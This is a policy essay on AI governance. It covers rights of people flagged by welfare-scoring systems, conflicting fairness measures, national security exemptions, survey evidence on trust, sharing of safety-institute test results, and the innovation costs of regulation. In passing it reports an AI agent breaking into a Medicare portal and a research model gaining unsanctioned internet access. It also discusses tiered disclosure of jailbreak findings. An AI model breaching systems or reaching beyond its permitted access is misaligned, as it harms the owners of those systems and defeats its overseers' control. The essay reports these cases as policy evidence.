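Suppose the agency stops a woman's payments after the system ranks her claim near the top. She can appeal to the agency and then to a court, as she could before AI. The AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role the system played in a decision that seriously affects her. She can also complain to the regulator that enforces the Act, or to the data protection authority if she thinks the agency misused her data.

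The agency may reply that an inspector made the decision and the AI only sorted the files. The convention's phrase "substantially informed" matters here. If the inspector opened her file only because of its rank, the system clearly influenced what happened, but a state could define the phrase narrowly enough to exclude such cases. EU law offers her some help, because the EU's top court ruled in December 2023, in a case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

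Even a successful appeal may fix only her own case. She knows only what happened to her, so she cannot see whether the system flags single mothers or immigrants more often than other people. The explanatory report therefore mentions complaints by public interest organisations, which can collect many cases, but leaves it to each country's law whether to allow them.

Groups like these won a similar case in February 2020, when a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from several agencies to flag possible fraud, including in welfare. The judges found that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because the government had not disclosed how the risk model worked, which left no way to check it. They did not need proof that the model was inaccurate to reach this finding.

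### How do you test a right?

In a typical hacking test, the agent either finds the hidden text or fails to. A rights violation is harder to test for because it is a legal conclusion, and judges often have to decide whether a harm was necessary, proportionate or justified. Tests can provide facts for that decision, but far more for some rights than for others.

| Right | What testers can measure | What still needs judgement |
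|---|---|---|
| Privacy | How often a system reveals personal data | Whether the agency needed the data at all |
| Equality | Error rates for different groups | Which differences are justified |
| Due process | Waiting times, and how often appeals succeed | Whether people had a real chance to put their case |
| Dignity | Very little, except how people say they felt | Whether the agency treated them as people |

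Some of the measurements in the table are also ambiguous. A 40% success rate for appeals could mean that the original decisions are very poor or that the appeals system is unusually good. It is hard to imagine a benchmark for the explanatory report's principle that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points".

Equality looks like the easiest right to measure, but even here the numbers can conflict. Suppose that the welfare agency compares two groups of claimants and finds this:

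| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims with an error | 500 | 1,000 |
| Claims the system flags | 600 | 1,200 |
| Flagged claims with an error | 300 | 600 |
| Correct claims flagged by mistake | 300 of 9,500 (3.2%) | 600 of 9,000 (6.7%) |

The system finds 60% of the errors in each group, and half of its flags are right in each group, so it treats the groups equally by those two measures. But an honest claimant in group B is about twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group A.

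Better engineering would not necessarily remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of claims with an error, *s* the share of errors that the system finds, and *v* the share of flags that are right. The share of correct claims that the system flags by mistake is

*s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *s* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must also differ, unless the system finds no errors or never flags a correct claim. The agency therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most, a choice more for lawmakers and judges than for testers.

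The values of *p* may also be wrong. If inspectors used to check group B more often, they will have found more of its errors, and the system will have learned from those records. To look for this bias, the agency needs to know which group each claimant belongs to, but it may not have collected data on ethnicity or may not be allowed to use it. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect bias only under strict conditions.

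### Should the institutes test for harm to rights?

The British and American institutes now focus on security and leave out bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected when Britain made this change. Critics fear that institutes will spend years studying disasters that may never happen while nobody tests the systems already used to decide who gets a job or a benefit.

Defenders of a narrow remit reply that other regulators already deal with discrimination and privacy, and that a focused institute can hire experts and keep up with new models. An institute that had to study everything from bioweapons to benefit claims might do all of it badly. Harm to rights also depends heavily on how a model is used. The same language model could rank welfare claims or write poems, and an institute could not learn from tests before release whether a particular agency would stop people's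 payments too soon.

The argument about use is good, but the argument that other regulators cover the problem is weaker in practice. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission has had a budget of about £17 million a year for all its work on equality law, roughly a quarter of what the AI Security Institute gets. The data protection regulator is much larger, with over a thousand staff, but it deals mainly with personal data. These regulators also rely partly on complaints, and people cannot complain about discrimination they don't notice. An equality committee of PACE warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

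Some harms also begin in the model itself. If a model has memorised people's medical records or rates identical job applications differently according to the applicant's name, thousands of organisations that use it may inherit the problem. A small welfare office is unlikely to find it. The Network's joint exercises included prompts about privacy, so the institutes have some experience of testing for rights problems.

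Institutes could sensibly develop tests for bias and data leaks in widely used models, while rights regulators decide what the results mean in law and investigate particular uses. Institutes wouldn't have to judge what dignity means. But this would cost money, and the British and American governments would have to reverse a deliberate choice.

### Do democracies meet their own standard?

The rules are weakest where the state has the most power over people.

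| Area | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| National security | States don't have to apply it | Exempt if the system is used only for this |
| Defence | Outside the convention | Exempt if the system is used only for this |
| Policing | Covered, unless national security is at stake | Mostly covered, with exceptions |
| Migration | Covered, but states can adapt their measures | Mostly covered, with exceptions |

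The defence exemption exists because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from all its work. The national security exemption was a choice, and it attracted more criticism. SecurityWeek pointed out that in tense times a government can call almost anything a matter of national security. It also quoted Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who said the convention's principles were "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce them effectively.

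Security services covered by the exemption must still follow international human rights law. The explanatory report says that any interference with rights needs a basis in law. Where the relevant treaties require it, the interference must also be necessary and proportionate. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from CINGO, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, stressed the central place of the European Convention on Human Rights. That older treaty lets governments restrict privacy for national security, but they must justify each restriction.

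The exemption removes the newer duties to document a system, assess its risks and give people enough information to complain. Without these duties, someone a security service has wrongly flagged may never learn that an AI system was involved, and so may be unable to use the rights they still have.

The AI Act's exceptions for police and border guards are narrower, but some are still significant. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except in a few cases, such as searching for a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. In those cases, police must carry out an Article 27 assessment and normally get approval from a judge or independent authority first. The ban on systems that infer people's emotions covers workplaces and schools but not borders. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

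The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, said in 2020 that states should not use AI for repressive purposes and named facial recognition as a particular concern. The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave the coalition.

Courts can sometimes enforce the standard where AI rules do not. In August 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. One reason was that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. An existing equality law required this check, and it led to a later test of the software by Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The test found that differences in results between ethnic groups depended on how strong a match had to be before the system reported it. At stricter settings the differences were not statistically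 significant.

Police and border agencies have some good reasons for secrecy. If they published how a system detects forged passports, forgers would learn to evade it. But that doesn't justify withholding the details from an independent regulator with security clearance. The AI Act partly reflects this by letting certain national authorities see the non-public part of the database. The convention could have required the same kind of confidential oversight for national security, but its drafters left that to each state.

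## Do shared rules make AI more trusted?

Shared rules can make AI systems safer and help governments use each other's test results, but there is little good evidence that they make the public trust AI more. Official texts often don't separate these effects. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that public trust and wider use both depend on a common understanding of what drives a system's behaviour. But the public can trust a system more or less than it deserves, and a government can rely on a foreign test that its citizens have never heard of.

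### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something, while trustworthiness is whether they deserve it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks public debate pays too much attention to trust, and in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* she called the usual aim of having more trust "misconceived". *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernie Madoff, an American financier who cheated his clients out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. His clients trusted him a great deal, and trusting him more would have increased their losses.

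O'Neill argued that people should aim for well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust. To place trust well, they need to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in a particular matter. A doctor might reasonably trust a model to summarise a patient's notes but not to choose the dose of a drug.

Publishing information doesn't always help people make this judgement. O'Neill pointed out that transparency only puts material in the public domain, where readers with little time or expertise may be unable to find, understand or check it. Transparency can also lower trust. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) cites annual reports to the British Parliament on animal experiments, which were meant to show that scientists deserved trust but seem to have made the public more suspicious of them. That isn't necessarily a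 failure, since some readers may have learned about experiments they had good reason to dislike.

### What the AI Act counts as trustworthy

In 2020 the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and planned rules that would create an "ecosystem of trust". The AI Act kept this aim. Its Article 1, which *Beyond Trustworthy AI* quotes, says the law should "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence".

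Laux and colleagues objected that the Commission's 2021 draft treated "trustworthy" as meaning that the risks were acceptable. The draft banned uses with unacceptable risks. Developers of high-risk systems had to reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level and complete an assessment before selling them.

The difficulty is who decides what is acceptable. The developer of the welfare agency's system might accept that it flags 4,000 honest claimants because human inspectors would have flagged 5,000, but the claimants had no say, and some of them could lose their income. Laux and colleagues also argued that trustworthiness has to be maintained through repeated checks and accountability, so an assessment before sale is not enough. The final Act addresses part of this criticism by giving people a right to complain and requiring many public bodies to assess the effects on people's rights.

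*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* is more favourable to the law. High-risk systems will carry the CE mark, which already appears on toys and machines sold in Europe, and regulators will oversee the process behind it. The mark lets people rely on other people's expertise without checking the system themselves, as they already do with lifts.

This reply holds if the checks are reliable. But many developers of high-risk systems can assess their own products, and Laux and colleagues warned that outside assessors have a reason to please the developers who choose and pay them. Checks on medical devices have failed before. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone, although the implants carried the CE mark, which the women who received them had trusted.

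### What surveys can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on public trust comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, helped pay for the study, but the university team ran it independently.

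Only 46% of people were willing to trust AI, yet 66% used it at least once every few months. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 43% thought the current rules and safeguards were adequate.

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 39% | 57% |
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% |
| Think current safeguards are adequate | 37% | 55% |
| Have had some training in AI | 32% | 50% |

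People who thought the rules were adequate also tended to trust AI. The correlation was 0.67 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). That is high for a survey of attitudes, and Gillespie and colleagues took it as a sign that good regulation matters for adoption.

But 83% of people didn't know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic, where the AI Act was already in force, only 5% knew of one. Across all respondents, 43% called the rules adequate but only 17% knew of any, so roughly a quarter must have approved of rules they didn't know existed. Their answers probably reflect a general feeling that somebody is in control of AI.

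A general feeling of this kind can produce a correlation even if rules have no effect on trust. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 optimists and 1,000 pessimists, and within each group, people's opinion of the rules doesn't affect whether they trust AI.

| | Think rules are adequate | Of these, trust AI | Think rules are inadequate | Of these, trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 800 | 640 (80%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |
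| Pessimists | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 680 (68%) | 1,000 | 320 (32%) |

In the whole hypothetical sample, people who think the rules are adequate are more than twice as likely to trust AI, but persuading a pessimist that the rules are adequate would not change that person's trust. Something similar may be happening in the real survey, where people with high incomes were far more likely than people with low incomes to think the rules were sufficient (69% against 28%) and also trusted AI more. Trust could also affect what people think of the rules, if those who enjoy using AI assume that somebody must be regulating it properly.

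Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model in which "institutional" factors had the strongest link to trust, at 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. But the institutional factors combine people's opinion of the rules with their confidence in companies, universities and governments. The data come from a single survey, so the direction of cause and effect is an assumption. The model's final outcome is also whether people accept AI, not whether they use it.

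Survey evidence is more encouraging. About 83% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it met international standards, and 74% said the same of a check by an independent third party, the least popular of the eight safeguards offered. But it is easy to approve of a safeguard in a survey, and people are not very good at predicting their own behaviour.

A rule may also reassure only people who trust whoever made it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The same safety requirement could therefore affect public trust differently depending on which government announced it.

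### Do people need to trust AI before they use it?

Officials argue that rules raise trust and that trust raises adoption. Both claims look weak in the figures for 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in late 2022 and again two years later.

The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while their average trust in it fell from 4.5 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale. In Brazil, the share who trusted AI at work fell from 77% to 56%. Gillespie and colleagues explained that the two surveys used separate samples, so they show general trends rather than changes in individuals. Trust probably fell partly because more people had seen AI make mistakes.

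The European Union also adopted the AI Act between the two surveys. Average opinion across the 17 countries on whether AI rules were adequate did not change, and in Germany the share who thought they were adequate fell from 41% to 31%. Most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect, so this is a poor test of what the law can do, but it suggests that passing a famous law is not enough to reassure people.

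Distrust isn't the main reason people avoid AI at work. Of the 27% of employees who never used it, 58% said AI wasn't helpful or necessary for their job, and only 12% said they didn't trust it. That 12% is about 3% of all employees, so a rule that completely removed their distrust would raise the share of employees who use AI by about three percentage points at most.

This calculation probably understates the importance of trust. Employees who trusted AI more also used it more often. Someone willing to use a chatbot to write emails may also refuse to let one diagnose an illness. Use is also a bad measure of trust when people have no choice. If a welfare agency adopts AI, claimants have to deal with the system whether or not they trust it.

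Some people already trust AI too much. Among employees who used it at work, 66% had at some point relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. More trust would probably make this worse.

Company rules don't clearly prevent careless use of AI. Among employees whose employer had banned generative AI, 67% reported behaviour such as uploading confidential information to public AI tools, compared with 33% where there was no policy. Many people ignore bans, but the figures don't show that bans backfire, because some employers may have introduced one in response to this behaviour.

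Even a successful safety rule could lead to worse results if it made users careless. Suppose that a model gives wrong answers 10% of the time, and that users check half of its answers and catch every error in that half. They then miss errors in 5% of all answers. A new rule reduces the error rate to 8%, but users feel reassured and check only a quarter of the answers, so they now miss errors in 6% of all answers. Users had reason to trust the model more, but they increased their trust too much.

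### What experiments add

Experiments can separate cause from correlation, because researchers decide at random what each person sees. Laux and colleagues reviewed 33 empirical papers on trust in public-sector AI, which they found in a search in April 2022. The results were mixed:

- Aoki asked people in Japan about care plans for nursing patients. More of them trusted a plan made with AI when they heard that a human was still involved in the decision.
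- Yalcin and colleagues found that Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones. They were less willing to take a case to an algorithmic judge, even though they recognised that it might be quicker and cheaper.
- Kennedy and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from humans, including experts, when predicting world events or whether criminals would reoffend. Making the algorithm more transparent had little effect.

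The Japanese result seems to support rules that require human oversight, but it also shows how easily trust can be misplaced. Laux and colleagues pointed out that people may feel reassured by a human who has almost no influence on the decision. None of the papers in the review had participants from the European Union, so they are weak evidence about how Europeans will react to the AI Act.

Certification labels may make people trust AI more. Scharowski and colleagues tested them with 302 people in 2023 and found that a label increased participants' stated trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But the participants were reacting to imagined situations, and the result doesn't show whether they could tell a well-earned label from a worthless one.

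The AI Act will soon provide a more realistic test. Researchers could measure trust in hiring software in the European Union and Britain before the Act's rules for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, then again two years later. If trust rose from 40% to 46% in the European Union and from 40% to 44% in Britain, the best estimate of the Act's effect would be two percentage points, the difference between the two increases. Researchers should also measure whether people became better at avoiding bad systems, which would be more useful than higher trust.

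### Why institutes keep secrets from each other

Governments also have to decide whose assessments of AI to trust. In April 2026 Britain's institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall had reason to promote the institute, but her claim is plausible because few governments can run such tests themselves.

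To rely on a foreign test, a government needs to know how the testers ran it, but institutes often have good reasons not to explain everything, such as protecting the trade secrets developers show them. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warned that companies might stop cooperating if an institute shared their information too widely. The Network also includes the European Union's AI Office, which can fine developers, so a company might be especially nervous about that office seeing its British test results.

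Some findings are dangerous to leak, because a detailed account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each institute had an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten.

Governments may also classify their results. Under President Trump's June 2026 order, the NSA's director decides when to share classified assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers. A foreign government might therefore hear that a model is dangerous without seeing the evidence. In a letter that month, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that open findings help later researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). One of the letter's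 two recipients was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Gizmodo named him among the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing.

Test questions lose their value if developers train models on them. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a type of problem, and 100 of a test's 200 questions leak into its training data. If it memorises those answers, it will get all 100 leaked questions and 60 of the others right, for a score of 80%. An institute that keeps some questions private can spot the gap between the model's scores on leaked and private questions, but other institutes then can't fully repeat its test.

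### What they can share, and with whom

Thurnherr proposed asking whether a piece of information would be useful to share, whether it contains trade secrets, and how much harm a leak could do.

| Information | Thurnherr's advice |
|---|---|
| Testing standards, software, definitions of an incident | Share with the whole Network |
| Results after a model's release, detailed test methods, risk forecasts | Decide case by case |
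| Results before release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Keep from the Network for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

This is sensible, but the last row includes what other governments would most want. A warning before release gives them time to prepare. If they only get a report afterwards, criminals may already be using the model by the time it arrives.

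Canada's institute made a similar case for "selective disclosure" in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It argued that evaluators should be as open as possible by default, always explain a test's purpose, methods, uncertainties and conflicts of interest, and then adjust the details to the audience. For a newly discovered jailbreak, the public might get a general description of the weakness, trusted governments the method, and the developer everything it needs to fix it.

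An institute could call a finding "sensitive" because it is embarrassing, which is also a danger with the repository planned under the Paris Declaration. To guard against this, an institute could list what it has withheld and why, and let a trusted outsider check the full record.

Britain and Canada agreed to share more with each other when they renewed their 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026. They will now use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes is a decades-old intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The two countries' AI safety institutes will also regularly exchange information on models' abilities and testing methods, and the governments will work on compatible security standards. They are only "exploring"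 staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Staff exchanges could be the most useful part of this coordination. A Canadian researcher who has watched the British team run a test can tell colleagues whether it was done competently, without sharing the secret test questions. That would give Canada a much better reason to trust the result than a diplomatic promise would.

Britain and Australia also agreed in May 2026 to share information on frontier models and research findings, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia and Canada plan to exchange methods, tools and evaluations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety*.

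These arrangements could leave the Network with two levels of membership. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States belong to both the Network and the Five Eyes, but the other six members, including France, Japan and Kenya, lack member access to the alliance's channels. They may get the testing manuals but not the warnings shared within the Five Eyes. Still, sharing a warning secretly with two governments is better than not sharing it at all.

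Even close allies can share only the information they have. Britain and Australia made their agreement less than four weeks before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, but Australia's institute learned of the breach only after OpenAI's late report.

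## Do safety rules help or hinder innovation?

Safety rules usually take up staff time and delay some products, and these burdens affect small companies most. The rules may make up for this through fewer accidents, more customers or better products, but nobody has properly measured whether they do for frontier AI. Most of the useful evidence comes from other laws. The European Union's data protection law probably reduced investment in young technology companies for a while, but most estimates show no clear effect of environmental rules on competitiveness.

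Official texts are more optimistic. The Seoul Declaration of 2024 treated safety, innovation and inclusion as connected goals. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation, as *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) explains.

### Three claims in one

"Safety and innovation support each other" can mean at least three things:

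1. Rules increase the total amount of innovation.
2. Safety effort makes innovation effort more productive, and the reverse. Economists call this complementarity.
3. Rules change what companies invent without reducing how much they invent.

Let *i* be a company's innovation effort, *s* its safety effort, and *V*(*i*, *s*) the value of what it invents. Complementarity means that

∂²*V*/∂*i*∂*s* > 0.

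This condition means that an extra hour of work on new products is worth more when the company also does more safety work, and vice versa.

The second claim can be true even if the first is false. For example, a rule might make a company move 20 of its 100 engineers to safety work, and the other 80 might become more productive because the company withdraws fewer products and finds more customers.

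| | No rule | Rule with a small benefit | Rule with a large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers on new products | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Engineers on safety | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Value per product engineer | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Total value of new products | 100 | 88 | 104 |

Safety work makes product work more valuable in both of the last two columns, but total innovation falls in one and rises in the other. The break-even value per engineer is 1.25, because 80 × 1.25 = 100. If a rule moves a share *a* of the engineers to safety, the productivity of the rest must rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*) to break even. A rule that moves 5% of the engineers to safety requires a gain of only about 5%, which is much more plausible than 25%.

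The company might also hire more people, since each product engineer is now worth more. With the small benefit, it would need about 91 product engineers and 20 safety engineers to get back to 100.

The third claim depends on what counts as innovation. If the 20 safety engineers invent monitoring tools worth 12, the total in the middle column returns to 100, and the rule has redirected innovation without reducing it. Someone who counts only new products would still see a 12% fall.

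Officials who cite the second claim as proof of the first therefore leave out a step in the argument. Their critics make a similar mistake if they assume that a costly rule can't make the remaining work more valuable.

### How safety could pay for itself

If safety work made a company more profitable, the company would presumably do it without a rule. Economists raised this objection to similar claims about pollution laws. One answer is that some of the benefit goes to other companies.

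Suppose that an industry has ten companies, and that an accident at any of them leads governments to restrict them all. Each company can spend $3 million on safety, which saves every company in the industry $1 million in expected losses. A company acting alone would spend $3 million to save itself $1 million, so it won't do it. If a rule makes all ten spend the money, each pays $3 million and saves $10 million. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and an enforced rule can solve it. The Medicare breach also had consequences for other companies, since the regulator that Australia now plans would cover OpenAI's rivals as well.

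Sudden restrictions can also be expensive for companies that use AI. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, and the service returned about four weeks later. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an investment firm's summary of a study by Bertomeu and colleagues, reports that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse during the ban than those of similar European companies. The result shows how much a restriction can hurt companies, but it also gives them a reason to prefer predictable rules to emergency bans.

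The argument for legal certainty is that companies can plan their investments when they know which tests they must pass, but may wait if they expect a law and don't know its contents. Rules bring this benefit only once their details are ready. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop, found significant hurdles to putting the AI Act into practice even before all its rules applied. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, weighed the case for postponing parts of the Act. More time could give companies a clearer path to compliance, but delay would also weaken the European Union's influence over global standards.

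Governments can also let companies experiment under supervision. The AI Act requires every member state to provide a regulatory sandbox, where developers can test a system with a regulator's help before they sell it. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which rejects the idea that regulation impedes innovation, points out that the Act exempts companies from its fines for infringements during the tests if they follow the agreed plan in good faith. That should help a small company whose idea raises legal problems, as long as the regulator has enough staff to answer its questions.

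A single rule that works in many markets also saves money. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act in their public disclosures were based outside the European Union. But companies that mention the law may not apply it everywhere, and some technology companies have responded to earlier EU laws by making separate European versions of their products.

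Officials often add that rules make people trust AI and therefore use it, but the survey evidence for this is weak.

### A small company and a large one

Many compliance costs don't grow much with the size of the company. According to TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August*, a three-person startup whose software screens job applications has the same high-risk duties as a company with 10,000 staff. The article puts the cost of showing that such a system complies at six figures.

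Here is how that could work out if the cost were €150,000 for both companies. The other figures are invented.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 10,000 |
| Annual revenue | €400,000 | €2 billion |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 37.5% | 0.0075% |
| Expected profit from the software before compliance | €120,000 | €6 million |
| Expected profit after compliance | −€30,000 | €5.85 million |

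The small company drops the product, while the cost barely affects the large one. Even if the large company paid ten times as much, it would still expect a profit of €4.5 million. It would also have one fewer competitor, so a large company can gain from a rule it complains about.

Exempting small companies would solve this problem, but if a big employer buys the startup's software, a bias in it could affect as many applicants as a bias in the large company's version. Cheaper paperwork, free advice and sandboxes for small companies are probably better than a full exemption.

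The problem is much smaller for rules on frontier models, which apply mainly to large developers. Startups that build on those developers' models don't have to meet these rules, although they may have to wait longer for new models.

TechRound cites a February 2026 survey by ACT, a trade association for app developers, in which 58% of developers in the European Union and Britain reported delaying a launch because of regulation. Average losses were between €94,000 and €322,000 a year. These figures are companies' own estimates, and ACT lobbies on regulation. They can't all be about the EU's AI Act, because it doesn't apply to Britain as it does to EU members.

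### What a delay costs

OpenAI has provided better evidence that safety measures slow development. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it wrote that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

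In the short run, the delay made customers wait and presumably reduced OpenAI's sales. But OpenAI set these requirements itself, so its experience is evidence about the effects of safety work, not of a law. The delay also seems to have been fairly short.

Would a rule that delayed a new model's release by four weeks for more testing be worthwhile? Suppose the model would earn its developer an extra $50 million a week, and the added testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the developer $15 billion and everyone else a total of $10 billion.

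- The developer loses $200 million by waiting.
- It avoids an expected loss of 1% × $15 billion = $150 million, so it prefers to release the model now.
- Other people avoid an expected loss of 1% × $10 billion = $100 million.

The total benefit of waiting is $250 million, which is $50 million more than the developer loses. A rule requiring the wait would therefore reduce the developer's profit but still leave society better off, unless the delay cost customers more than $50 million. So evidence that a rule slows innovation doesn't settle whether the rule is good. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities well, which is one reason people disagree so much about the rules.

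### Investment after Europe's privacy law

Researchers have studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) more than any other digital rule. It took effect in May 2018 and requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment deals in European and American technology ventures before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In the first few months, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the European Union fell by 17.6% and the average deal size fell by 39.6%.

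The researchers later extended the data to cover January 2014 to April 2019 and found a relative fall in monthly deals of 26.1%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the society that published the final study. The fall was larger for ventures that relied heavily on data (about 31%) and for those up to three years old (30.3%), as the fixed-cost argument predicts. The researchers also blamed uncertainty about how regulators in different countries would enforce the law.

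Comparing Europe with the United States controls for anything that affected both, such as a worldwide boom in technology. But it can exaggerate the damage to Europe if investors moved their money from one to the other. If each side starts with 100 deals and ten move from Europe to the United States, Europe has 90 and the United States 110. Europe has lost 10% of its deals but now has 18% fewer than the United States. This is less of a concern because the researchers found similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States.

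A follow-up study, NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), covers 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. Deals by European investors showed no statistically significant fall. The pullback by American investors became smaller over time.

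The law apparently bothered investors less if they knew the European system. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also found that American investors less often led a group of investors or invested alone, and that many joined European investors instead. If unfamiliarity caused much of the damage, using the same definitions and tests in several countries should reduce it, because an investor in Boston would already know most of what a company in Berlin has to do.

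### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported much larger effects. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

Their model explains why a law can affect new and existing apps differently. A developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of creating it. Suppose an app is expected to earn €100,000 and would cost €90,000 to create. If a privacy law raises the cost to €95,000 and cuts revenue from targeted advertising by €10,000, the app would earn only €90,000, less than it costs, and the developer would abandon it.

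If the same app already existed, the €90,000 would already be spent. Its owner would only compare the remaining revenue with the cost of making the app comply, perhaps €5,000, and would keep it. An app that earned only €12,000 would be left with €2,000, too little to cover that cost, and would disappear.

Losing even the apps that seem least profitable can matter, because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model that leaves out the value of better privacy, they estimated that the fall in new apps would reduce the benefit to consumers by 32% in the long run.

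A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had caused much of the fall. Google began a large purge of outdated and low-quality apps around the same time, and the Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store, which had to follow the same law, had no similar drop. Europe also provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law made a third of the world's apps unprofitable.

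This criticism is convincing about the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that the effect was zero, and the Oxford reply didn't claim it was. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. Google's purge can't explain those answers, and the survey left out developers who had gone out of business.

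### Can a privacy law stand in for AI rules?

GDPR is a reasonable guide to the possible effects of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but a poor one to the effects of rules on frontier AI.

| | GDPR | High-risk AI rules | Frontier AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Almost any organisation that handles EU residents' data | Developers and users of AI for purposes such as hiring and credit | A small number of developers |
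| Typical size | Often very small | Mixed | Usually very large |
| Main burden | Limits on using data, plus paperwork | Design requirements, checks and paperwork | Tests, security and incident reports |
| Direct loss of revenue | Less targeted advertising | Some products become unprofitable | Later releases |

The studies of GDPR found the most damage among young companies that depend on personal data, few of which train frontier models. GDPR also restricts the use of data that companies need to make money, while a developer required to test a model for cyber risks can still sell it if it passes.

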